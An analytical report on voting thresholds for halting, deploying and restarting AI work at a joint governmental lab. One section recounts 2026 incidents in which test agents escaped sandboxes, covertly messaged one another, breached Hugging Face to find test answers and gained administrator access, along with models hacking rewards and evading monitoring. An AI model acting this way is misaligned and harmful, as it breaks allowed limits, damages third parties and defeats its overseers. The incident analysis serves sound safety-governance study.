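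Renewal also has drawbacks. Every vote gives members a new chance to hold out for better terms, and waiting for a vote is slow in an emergency. If a danger is equally likely to appear on any day of a 90-day period, the next vote is 45 days away on average. Shorter periods reduce the wait but lead to more bargaining, so a lab would still need a separate way to order an immediate halt.

Rae points out that Wicksell's system has no meaning where spending isn't involved. Training and running a model fit the system well, because both use computing power that the lab can stop supplying. Releasing a model's weights doesn't fit, because once outsiders have copies, the lab has nothing left to renew, and members can refuse only in the original vote.

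## Why can the best threshold for halting differ from the best threshold for deploying?

The best thresholds differ when deploying and halting have different costs. A high threshold is best when outvoted members could lose a lot and delay would do little harm. If a halt would do its opponents little harm and every month of delay is dangerous, a low threshold is best. In the nine-member example, with illustrative costs, the best threshold is seven votes for deploying a powerful model and four for pausing its training. If the pause would make the lab lose its lead permanently, the best threshold for halting could also be seven.

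### If reaching a decision cost nothing

Suppose first that members can vote immediately without bargaining, so decision costs are zero. If a deployment harms each opponent by $L$ and benefits each supporter by $G$, the best threshold under Malyshev's formula is $L/(L+G)$. When $L$ is three times $G$, this is 75 per cent, or seven votes out of nine.

Now suppose the model is running and the members vote on whether to switch it off. If the halt only undoes the deployment, each member the model was harming gains $L$, and each member it was helping loses $G$. $L$ and $G$ swap places in the formula, so the threshold is $G/(L+G)$, which is 25 per cent, or three votes out of nine.

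The two thresholds are consistent because three members can block a deployment that needs seven votes and can also end it later. If halting also took seven votes, five members could change their minds after a unanimous vote to deploy and still be unable to switch the model off.

A threshold of three out of nine follows from the same reasoning as a supermajority, though it may look undemocratic. Engelmann and colleagues give the example of late opening hours at a public library, which matter little to most people but a lot to the few who can't come at any other time. So a few votes should be enough to extend the hours.

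In practice, switching a model off seldom puts everyone back where they started. Customers have built services on it, and the lab has turned down other work. Suppose the halt costs every member an extra amount $X$. An opponent of the halt then loses $G+X$, a supporter gains $L-X$, and the threshold becomes

$$\frac{G+X}{L+G}$$

With $G=1$ and $L=3$, an extra cost $X$ of 1 raises the halting threshold from 25 to 50 per cent. An extra cost of 2 raises it to 75 per cent, the same as for deploying, and an extra cost of 2.5 raises it to 87.5 per cent. In general, halting should need fewer votes than deploying if $X$ is less than $L-G$, the same number if the two are equal, and more if $X$ is greater.

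### Unequal votes

A lab whose members have unequal votes can still use different thresholds for halting and deploying. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) look for the voting rule that maximises the total welfare of citizens in a union of countries. They find that the union can work out the weight of each country's vote separately from the threshold. The weights depend on each country's population and on how its citizens' preferences are distributed. The threshold depends on how strongly people favour the status quo compared with change.

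The members of Forethought's lab could therefore keep their vote shares and adopt a lower threshold for halting. If governments held all the equity and a halt required 25 per cent of the votes, the United States could order one alone. The other governments would hold 48 per cent of the votes and could order a halt if just over half of those votes supported it.

In Barberà and Jackson's most general rule, a country's vote for change can also have a different weight from its vote against. In one example with three countries, every vote weighs 1 except the third country's vote for the status quo, which weighs more than 2 because it indicates stronger feelings. That country can block a change that both the others want, but it can't impose one. A joint lab could use such a rule to protect a government whose hospitals depend on a model, by giving that government's vote against withdrawing the model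 more weight than its vote in favour.

### Adding the cost of delay

Decision costs change the result because a halt that comes late may be worth little. The total cost to a member of the nine-member lab is

$$T(k) = h\,A(k) + h\,B(k) + c\,W(k)$$

where $k$ is the number of votes needed and $h$ is what a member loses when the group overrules it. $A$ is the average share of members opposed when a sound proposal passes. $B$ is the average share that the group overrules in a single vote on an unsound proposal, counting failed votes as zero. $W$ is the expected extra wait for a sound proposal, in months, and $c$ is the cost of each month.

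$A$ and $W$ come from the earlier calculations, in which each member favours a sound proposal with probability 0.7. The probability is now 0.2 for unsound proposals. The example weights one sound proposal and one unsound proposal equally. All the numbers are illustrative.

For a deployment, being overruled costs a member 100 units and a month's delay costs 5. These values fit a powerful model that could badly harm a member who opposes deploying it, but that has benefits that can wait. For a halt, being overruled costs 10 and a month's delay costs 20. These values fit a short pause in a training run that may be dangerous. The pause only postpones what its opponents want, while any danger continues until the pause begins.

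| Votes needed ($k$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share opposed, sound proposal ($A$) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.290 | 0.268 | 0.227 | 0.165 | 0.088 | 0 |
| Share overruled, unsound proposal ($B$) | 0.666 | 0.397 | 0.162 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Extra wait in months ($W$) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.16 | 4.10 | 23.8 |
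| Total cost, deploying | 96.6 | 69.7 | 46.1 | 33.6 | 28.2 | 24.6 | **22.4** | 29.3 | 118.9 |
| Total cost, halting | 9.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 | **3.9** | 5.0 | 9.7 | 24.9 | 82.9 | 475.6 |

The best threshold is seven votes for deploying and four for halting. Requiring a fifth vote to halt would reduce a member's external costs by only 0.6 units and add 1.7 units in delay costs.

Thresholds below four are worse for halting because they let through too many unsound halts. With a threshold of one, a member loses an average of 6.7 units from each unsound proposal, compared with 0.5 with a threshold of four. If members proposed ten unsound halts for every sound one, the best threshold would rise from four to five.

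In *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) find a similar trade-off in their model of collective search. Unanimity causes too much delay, while a threshold that is too low lets inefficient proposals pass. In Jehiel and Compte's later version, the best threshold is the probability that a given member gains more than the average from a proposal. If a typical deployment brings seven of nine members slightly more than the average and hurts the other two badly, the best threshold for deploying is seven-ninths. If a typical halt greatly helps three of the nine and slightly inconveniences the rest, the best threshold for halting is one-third.

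### Equal costs give equal thresholds

The formula for $T$ is the same for a deployment and a halt. If both have the same values of $h$ and $c$, and members are equally likely to support them, they have the same best threshold. The values of $h$ and $c$ affect the best threshold only through the ratio of $c$ to $h$, as the next table shows.

| A month's delay costs this many times the loss from being overruled | Best threshold |
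|---|---|
| Less than 0.004 | 9 |
| 0.004 to 0.026 | 8 |
| 0.026 to 0.079 | 7 |
| 0.079 to 0.19 | 6 |
| 0.19 to 0.70 | 5 |
| 0.70 to 5.8 | 4 |
| 5.8 to 61 | 3 |

The ratio is 0.05 for deploying and 2 for halting. Four votes remain the best threshold for halting if a month's delay costs anywhere from 7 to 58 units, so that result doesn't depend on a precise estimate. The best threshold for deploying holds over a much narrower range.

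The case for a low halting threshold also depends on assuming that members vote once a month. If they voted every day and decided from scratch each time, waiting for another vote would cost about 0.67 units instead of 20, and the best threshold for halting would be seven. Governments don't reconsider their positions from scratch every day, so daily votes would help much less than this calculation suggests. But a lab that can gather new evidence and vote again quickly needs a low threshold less than one whose members meet once a month.

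### When the lab cannot undo a halt

Halting can cost its opponents far more than 10 units. A four-month pause could use up the lab's whole lead over open-weight developers. If a rival then dominates the market, or sets the terms for everyone else's access to AI, the lab can't recover its position by resuming work. Suppose the halt therefore costs an overruled member 100 units, and the danger is mild enough that a month's delay costs 5. These costs equal those in the deployment example above, so the best threshold is again seven votes.

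Halting should then need more votes than some deployments. A minor update might impose an external cost of 10 units on an overruled member and a decision cost of 5 units on the group for each month of delay, so the best threshold would be five votes. A lab that used a low threshold for every halt and a high one for every deployment would get both of these decisions wrong.

The best threshold for halting depends on $c$ as well as $h$, so the prospect of losing the lead doesn't justify a high threshold by itself. If a month's delay in halting costs 20 units instead of 5, the best threshold falls from seven votes to five, even though an overruled member still loses 100. If the run is so dangerous that a month's delay costs 100, the best threshold is four again. Members who agree about the value of the lead may therefore disagree about the halting threshold because they disagree about the danger.

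### Why an irreversible decision calls for more votes

A lab that keeps a model's weights this year can still release them next year, but it can't reverse a release. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. A person deciding alone can't expect to lose by having the option to wait, since they can ignore it, but a group can, because members who would like to wait must consider how the others will vote later.

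*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can approve a project now or vote on it again later. The project lasts two periods if approved at the first vote and one if approved at the second. In each period the project runs, every voter pays a cost $c$ between 0 and 1 and has an even chance of receiving a benefit of 1. At the first vote, voters know whether they would benefit in the first period but not whether they would benefit in the second, which they learn before any second vote. The group cannot reverse an approval, and winners cannot compensate losers.

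If there is no second vote and every value of $c$ is equally likely, simple majority is best. With a second vote, the best threshold is between seven-elevenths (63.6 per cent) and about two-thirds. In an earlier version, *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions*, Messner and Polborn (2008) note that small groups may have to round up, so that two-thirds means four votes out of five. For nine voters, the best threshold within the same limits is six votes.

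Voters can become less cautious when the threshold rises, and this sometimes helps the group. For two projects in a group of nine, the table uses Messner and Polborn's formulas to compare what a voter expects from approving the project now with what they expect from waiting.

| Project and voter | Approve now | Wait, 5 votes needed | Wait, 6 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good project ($c=0.15$), voter who doesn't benefit at first | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
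| Bad project ($c=0.77$), voter who benefits at first | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.01 |

With a threshold of five, a voter who doesn't benefit from the good project at first prefers to wait, because the project will probably get another chance. With a threshold of six, that chance is smaller, so the voter approves the project immediately. Everyone then votes for it, so it passes more easily under the higher threshold.

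The bad project shows the opposite effect. With a threshold of five, voters who benefit at first approve the project even though they expect to lose from it overall, because if they waited, the others might approve it later anyway and they would have missed the early benefit. With a threshold of six, they have less reason to fear being outvoted later, so they vote to wait. A government in a joint lab might support a release it expected to regret because it thought the others would soon approve one without its vote.

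In this model, simple majority is the worst threshold from one half up to unanimity, so setting the threshold too high does less harm than setting it too low. But groups of more than five would do better still if they could vote only once, by simple majority, because the possibility of a second vote distorts the first.

The group can avoid this problem by using a lower threshold for the first vote and a supermajority for the second. A joint lab could likewise require more votes to approve a release that members had already rejected. Messner and Polborn warn that it is often hard to tell a new proposal from an old one. For example, supporters of a rejected model could retrain it slightly and present it as new.

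### The expectation that others will act anyway

In *Brexit*, the economists Benny Moldovanu and Frank Rosar (2021) model a large electorate that votes in every period on whether to leave a union. Voting continues until the electorate chooses to leave, which is permanent. In each period, a voter receives 1/2 from staying and either 1 or 0 from having left. The share of voters who would gain from leaving varies at random. The discount factor $\delta$ measures how much next period's payoff counts compared with this period's.

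If voters could reverse the decision to leave, they should leave whenever more than half would gain at the time. Because they can't, they should wait for a larger share, $p^*$. When every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, their condition for the best policy gives

$$p^* = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\delta}$$

The threshold is 59 per cent if $\delta$ is 0.5, meaning that the next period counts half as much as the present one. It is 76 per cent if $\delta$ is 0.9 and 91 per cent if it is 0.99. A group of nine would need six, seven and nine votes respectively. The more the members care about the future, the more option value they give up by acting early.

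If leaving would hurt most people in a typical period, and voters care enough about the future, they should never leave. But under simple majority they may leave quickly. A voter who expects the others to vote to leave soon has little to gain by holding out, so they vote on short-term interest. If everyone reasons this way, the expectation comes true. Moldovanu and Rosar find that the same conditions can also produce a better outcome, in which nobody votes to leave.

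In one example, leaving benefits an average of 43 per cent of voters in any period, and $\delta$ is 0.9. The best policy is never to leave, but with a threshold of 60 per cent, voters can end up leaving as soon as 60 per cent of them stand to gain in the short term. By the same formulas, only a threshold above about 78.5 per cent rules this out, so seven votes in a group of nine would fall just short.

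A threshold that is too low can therefore do great damage. In some cases, the loss under simple majority grows without limit as voters give more weight to the future. A threshold that is too high does less harm when leaving would benefit most people in a typical period. In that case, some people who would lose at first still vote to leave because they don't want to wait years for another chance. The long-run loss from the high threshold is smaller than what someone who gains from leaving gets in a single period.

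### Two votes instead of one

A second vote offers protection without a very high threshold. After the British referendum, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that leaving the European Union should have required two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60 per cent vote in the House of Commons. In *Brexit*, an earlier version of their paper, Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) analyse a simpler rule that requires a majority in two consecutive periods.

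Suppose a rule says that if voters choose to stay, they can't leave in the next period. Holding out is then worth something even to a person who expects the others to change their minds. When the best policy is never to leave, the rule prevents the bad outcome at any threshold of one half or more. When leaving is sometimes right, the rule causes unnecessary delay. A higher threshold makes that delay more likely, so two simple majorities often work better than two supermajorities.

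A joint lab could require two votes, months apart, before releasing a model's weights. But requiring two votes for an urgent halt would be a mistake, because the danger would continue between the votes.

In the 2021 version, Moldovanu and Rosar prefer a rule that makes the decision final if either leaving or staying gets a large enough majority, and otherwise calls another vote. If voters care enough about the future, this rule also prevents the bad outcome in cases where they should never leave, and it makes the exact threshold less important. At a joint lab, a large enough vote against releasing a model would permanently bar the lab from releasing it. The rule works only if the members can bind themselves to that decision, but a future group of governments could amend the treaty.

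Both models cover disagreements about who gains but not uncertainty about whether a project is dangerous, so they fit a dispute over military or commercial advantage better than one over the results of a safety test. They also assume that voters' interests can change. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold moves back towards simple majority as each voter's future interests become easier to predict, so governments with fixed positions benefit less from waiting.

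### The case for a high halting threshold

Messner and Polborn also find that the best threshold rises when the group may be able to undo a project at the second vote, even though mistakes are then easier to correct. In a group of 51, the best threshold is 34 votes when the group can never undo a project, and 35 or more when it often can. The same threshold applies to starting a project and to undoing one.

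Under simple majority, voters can easily reverse a project, so they consider only the current period. They approve whatever suits a majority at the time and drop it when the majority changes. Under a supermajority rule, a large group seldom reverses a decision. Voters know that the first decision will probably last, so they support projects that are worthwhile over the current period and the next.

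Easier reversal also makes voters who benefit at first more willing to approve bad projects, because they expect to be able to get out later. In a joint lab, a government with doubts about a model might likewise vote to deploy it because a few members could withdraw it if anything went wrong. Members may examine a deployment less carefully the more they rely on being able to halt it later.

Messner and Polborn assume that starting and undoing a project take the same number of votes, so they don't compare a high threshold for starting with a low one for stopping. Their model also doesn't include severe harm from waiting for another vote. Their argument is strongest for a widely used AI model whose benefits shift from one member to another, because frequent reversals would disrupt everybody's plans without making anyone safer.

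A high halting threshold also does more harm when the evidence is mixed than when it is clear. If a warning is so clear that each member has a 95 per cent chance of supporting a halt, a motion that needs seven of nine votes passes at the first attempt 99 per cent of the time. If each member has only an even chance of supporting it, the motion passes 9 per cent of the time when it needs seven votes and 75 per cent when it needs four. The choice of threshold therefore matters most for early warnings, when governments are still unsure what the evidence means.

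### Pausing, withdrawing, stopping and restarting

"Halting" covers decisions with very different costs, so a single threshold would suit some of them badly. The next table applies the nine-member formula to several decisions, again with illustrative costs.

| Decision | Loss if overruled ($h$) | Cost of a month's delay ($c$) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training for a month | 10 | 20 | 4 |
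| Withdraw a dangerous model that people use | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Stop for good, or pause until the lead is gone | 100 | 5 | 7 |
| Restart while the danger is unresolved | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Restart after tests have found no danger | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Pausing training is usually the least harmful of these. The lab can save its progress and continue later, and nobody outside it depends on an unfinished model. The main losses are time and the cost of idle chips.

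A member whose hospitals rely on a model might lose five times as much if the model is withdrawn as if training is paused. The lab could reduce this loss by keeping an older model available as a replacement, which would lower $h$ and therefore the threshold for withdrawal.

The table treats each decision separately, but the restart threshold affects the cost of a pause. Suppose a pause should last one month and costs its opponents 10 units a month. From the end of that month, members vote monthly on a sound proposal to restart, and each has the usual 70 per cent chance of supporting it. A higher restart threshold makes the pause last longer, so starting a pause should require more votes.

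| Votes needed to restart | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected length of the pause, in months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 24.8 |
| Loss to an overruled member | 11 | 14 | 22 | 51 | 248 |
| Best threshold for pausing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A low threshold for pausing therefore makes sense only if restarting is reasonably easy. But if restarting is too easy, two separate groups could keep reversing each other's decisions. With a pausing threshold of four votes, preventing this requires a restarting threshold of at least six. Six is higher than the table's recommended threshold once tests have found no danger, but it adds only about a week and a half to the average pause.

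A threshold of six still lets four members prolong a pause indefinitely. After four months, the pause might have used up the lab's lead and become nearly a permanent stop, which should take seven votes. The treaty could prevent this by making pauses lapse unless members extended them, as emergency limits do in the MIRI draft treaty, and by requiring more votes for longer extensions. Four votes might be enough for the first month, five for the second and third, and seven for anything longer.

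Members can take more time to decide on a permanent stop because training is already paused while they discuss it. If the pause lowers the cost of a month's delay from 5 units to 2, the best threshold for a permanent stop rises from seven votes to eight. Two members could then block a permanent stop, but the other seven could still extend the pause.

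## How quickly have AI developers halted their own systems after a warning?

In 2026 the time between a warning and a halt ranged from less than a day to more than three weeks. OpenAI received an alert about its AI agents on 27 June. It paused the agents' test for two days in early July but otherwise let it continue until 20 July, a week after the agents had broken into another company's systems. In September it noticed a similar escape within 15 minutes. A halt can come late because nobody has noticed the danger or because the people who noticed it haven't decided to stop, and a voting rule affects only the time spent deciding.

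### The alert in June and the breach in July

The agents were AI models that could use software tools and work for long periods without a person guiding them. OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. The tests ran in isolated computer environments, with some of the agents' usual safeguards switched off. Some agents got out of these environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The timeline is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

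| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get internet access they shouldn't have; around the same time, a team at OpenAI sees some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents in the cyber test take over an internal software service |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After the service fails, OpenAI discovers the takeover and takes the service offline |
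| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security monitor at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and stops the test |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible, then stops all related training and use |
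| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong and about one more to stop the test. In June, the alert came within a day of the takeover, but OpenAI took eight days to act on it.

In June, the on-call staff knew that the agents were using the service to pass messages to one another. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp the significance of those messages in early July, when they approved fixes and the tests resumed. Part of the delay was therefore due to a failure to pass information upwards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

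The halt on 20 July came too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The halt was still useful, because on 19 July agents were gaining administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own systems. After stopping the test, OpenAI took another five days to stop all training and use of the main model, and the last version ran for four more days after that.

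If OpenAI had stopped its cyber tests on 27 June and not resumed them until it understood the agents' messages, it would probably have prevented the breach, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking those tests. This isn't certain, because the main model had already learned in training to look for unintended routes around obstacles, and in May agents doing unrelated work had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face.

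OpenAI may have done more damage by restarting testing too early than by stopping it too late. It resumed after two days, once it had fixed the particular flaws it had found, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

### The training pauses announced in August

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately when each type of work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, disclosed a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold when the post appeared.

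Journalists asked OpenAI when its two-week pause began, but the company didn't answer, Shepparton News reported. If the pause started after OpenAI discovered its part in the attack and ended before the post appeared, it began between 20 July and 4 August, so the decision to pause took at most 15 days.

OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, its next flagship model, because of test results. On 7 August it announced that Astra might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, and that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily. No known harm was under way, so the time from harm to halt cannot be measured.

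OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

### Anthropic's late discovery

Anthropic took much longer, about three months, to notice incidents involving its own Claude models. During cyber tests in an outside partner's environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake, the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic began investigating only after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, and it reported three incidents on 30 July.

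Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its internal ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, doesn't date the decision, so it doesn't show how long the company took to decide. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments (the sets of tasks and tools that models practise on) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review and others a better automatic monitor.

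Earlier in the year Anthropic had acted much faster on a smaller problem. In February it saw signs that a model in training was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. It threw away three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the model had learned the behaviour. This is the clearest case of a halt that lost little work, which was possible because Anthropic noticed the problem early and had a recent version to return to.

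In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those it was using. But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic monitors' warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement on 27 June. In both cases the monitoring worked, but people decided that no halt was needed. Neither company's account includes the number of false alarms these people had dealt with, so it is hard to judge whether they were careless.

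Anthropic concedes in a later assessment that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour this far from what its developers intended.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the live internet. The company's expanded monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

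OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start on 20 September, the day of the incident.

Since the summer, OpenAI had cut its delay in noticing from eight days to 15 minutes, and its delay in deciding from eight days to less than one day. A new procedure, which OpenAI described in August, may explain part of the improvement. The most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June the on-call staff had needed a reason to stop the test.

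The September case was also easier because the model had only limited access and OpenAI was watching for exactly this kind of escape. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But its engineers built that monitoring after learning what had happened in July, so the replay is weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

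Independent reviewers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported in October that agents could have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Measures of how quickly a developer notices problems leave out any that its monitoring missed.

The published cases may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but only a handful of incidents have a dated timeline. Almost all the dates come from the two companies themselves.

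OpenAI decided not to deploy GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, so no halt was needed. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, gives the model as an example of one the company held back to have more time to meet its safety standards. While OpenAI deliberated, the public went without the model, but nobody outside the company was exposed to it.

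### What the pauses cost and what ended them

OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. It estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Noticing problems sooner requires this extra computing even if OpenAI never halts anything. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a campaign that began in April, and its product teams paused most new features.

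OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted a total of 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead over open-weight developers or an eighth of a seven-month lead. This comparison is rough, because other research continued during at least some of that time, which makes the real loss smaller, but the largest run was on hold for longer than two weeks. A closed rival could also gain from a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release timelines, since Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report.

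The harm the pauses avoided is harder to estimate, because there is no record of what would have happened without them. The September pause had one concrete benefit. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

The July incident supports the view that a late halt can be costly, but it doesn't fit well with the nine-member example's assumption that each month of delay costs the same. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several computer clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the damage to Hugging Face came in the first three days, and a halt on 14 July would have prevented almost none of it.

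Restart conditions became stricter over the year:

- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after repairing the flaws it knew about.
- Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests with partners following new rules on isolation, clear limits in the instructions to the model, and live monitoring.
- On 1 October OpenAI resumed training only after its own agents had tried to break out, and without live internet access for the models.

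Reports differ on whether OpenAI established how the model escaped in September. The Straits Times attributes the escape to a configuration error, while a Russian-language report, The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, states that the company couldn't identify the exact route. If The Geek is right, OpenAI relied on its general defences when it restarted, without being sure of the cause.

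OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This resembles the renewal rule a joint lab could borrow from Wicksell, except that continuing would require evidence as well as votes.

### How much a vote among governments would have changed

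OpenAI took eight days to notice the July breach, and Anthropic's delay was three months. Better information sharing might have shortened these delays, but no voting rule could have. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. A joint lab might notice problems sooner than a single company if its member governments could read the monitoring records and had experts to interpret them.

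Members would also need a right to be told promptly about incidents. The Geek reports that OpenAI's models gained unintended access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that the company's response had been inadequate. Australia would be a founding member of Forethought's joint lab, but it could not have used its vote to halt in response to such an incident until the lab told it what had happened.

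A voting rule could have made the most difference in the eight days after 27 June, when the evidence was available but ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that nine governments had seen the alert and each had a 30 per cent chance of supporting a halt. If any one government could order a halt, the chance of stopping the test at the first vote would have been 96 per cent. It would have been 27 per cent if a halt needed four votes and 0.4 per cent if it needed seven. But even the lowest threshold would have made no difference unless somebody had told the governments about the alert, and the staff who saw it didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test.

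A joint lab would also need time to consult its members. The council in the MIRI draft treaty would seek consensus for 24 hours before voting. An extra day would have made little difference in July, when nine days passed between the start of the breach and the halt. In September, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, so a day of consultation would have taken 80 times as long as everything before it. As a lab's monitoring improves, the vote accounts for more of the remaining delay.

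In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the alert came a little over 30 hours before the breach. A 24-hour debate would have left about six hours to vote and carry out the halt. If the alert had come only when the agents entered Hugging Face, they would have had administrator-level access well before the debate ended. People on duty must therefore be able to order the first halt themselves, as they now can at OpenAI.

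Governments would have more time to vote on restarting than on halting. The later pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks, long enough for nine governments to meet and examine the evidence. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, only two days after shutting down the compromised service. If restarting had required the governments' approval, the tests would probably have stayed off for longer, and someone might have asked why the agents were messaging each other.

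## What goes wrong when too few members can order a halt?

If one or two members can order a halt, the lab will often stop work for no good reason. A member can also threaten a halt to win something unrelated, and opposed groups may keep stopping and restarting the same work. In the nine-member example, requiring four votes to halt prevents most false alarms, and requiring six to restart prevents the members who opposed a halt from reversing it on their own. The treaty can limit the remaining damage by making halts expire, but then a justified halt may end too soon.

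### False alarms

Suppose that each of the nine members has a 20 per cent chance of favouring a halt when nothing is seriously wrong, and that they make their mistakes independently. If any one member can order a halt, the lab keeps working only if all nine judge correctly. The chance of that is $0.8^9$, or 13 per cent, so the lab stops needlessly 87 per cent of the time. The table shows how this figure falls as more votes are required for a halt.

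| Votes needed to halt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unsound halt passes | 87% | 56% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| Chance that a halt passes when the danger is real but the evidence is mixed | 99.8% | 98% | 91% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of halts that are false alarms | 90% | 85% | 74% | 53% | 28% |

In the second row, each member has an even chance of recognising a real danger. The last row assumes that the lab has ten groundless scares for every real danger. With a threshold of one vote, the lab would miss almost no real dangers, but nine out of ten halts would be false alarms. About half of halts would be false alarms with a threshold of four, the best threshold for a short pause in the earlier cost calculation. After many false alarms, members may also take the next warning less seriously.

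If the number of votes needed for a halt stays fixed, groundless halts become more likely as the lab admits more members. Four votes would stop the lab in 9 per cent of groundless scares with nine members, but in 35 per cent with 15. Raising the threshold helps only if members make different mistakes. If all nine relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong together, and a groundless halt would pass 20 per cent of the time under any threshold.

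Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, $N$ people each want to do what is best for everyone, but they estimate the value of an action with some random error. If each has a probability $p$ of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them acts is

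$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

When any member can order a halt, the most worried member decides for everyone. The larger the group, the further that member's estimate is likely to be from the truth, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

The curse applies equally to a rule that lets any one member authorise deployment, because the most optimistic member then decides. If each of nine governments has an independent 20 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and any of them can authorise its release, the lab will release it 87 per cent of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors say the same problem arises when any one member can block an action, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. They add that the curse is milder when others can undo the action, so it does less harm when the action is a short pause than when it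 is a release of weights.

A member who knows about the curse can correct for it by asking why nobody else has acted. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the action's value at 0.54 or more, on a scale where the typical error is 1. With four people, the cutoff rises to 1. A government with the power to halt alone should likewise demand stronger evidence than it normally would, because eight others have seen the danger and done nothing. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that whether the curse affects people depends on how they reason. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do such calculations well.

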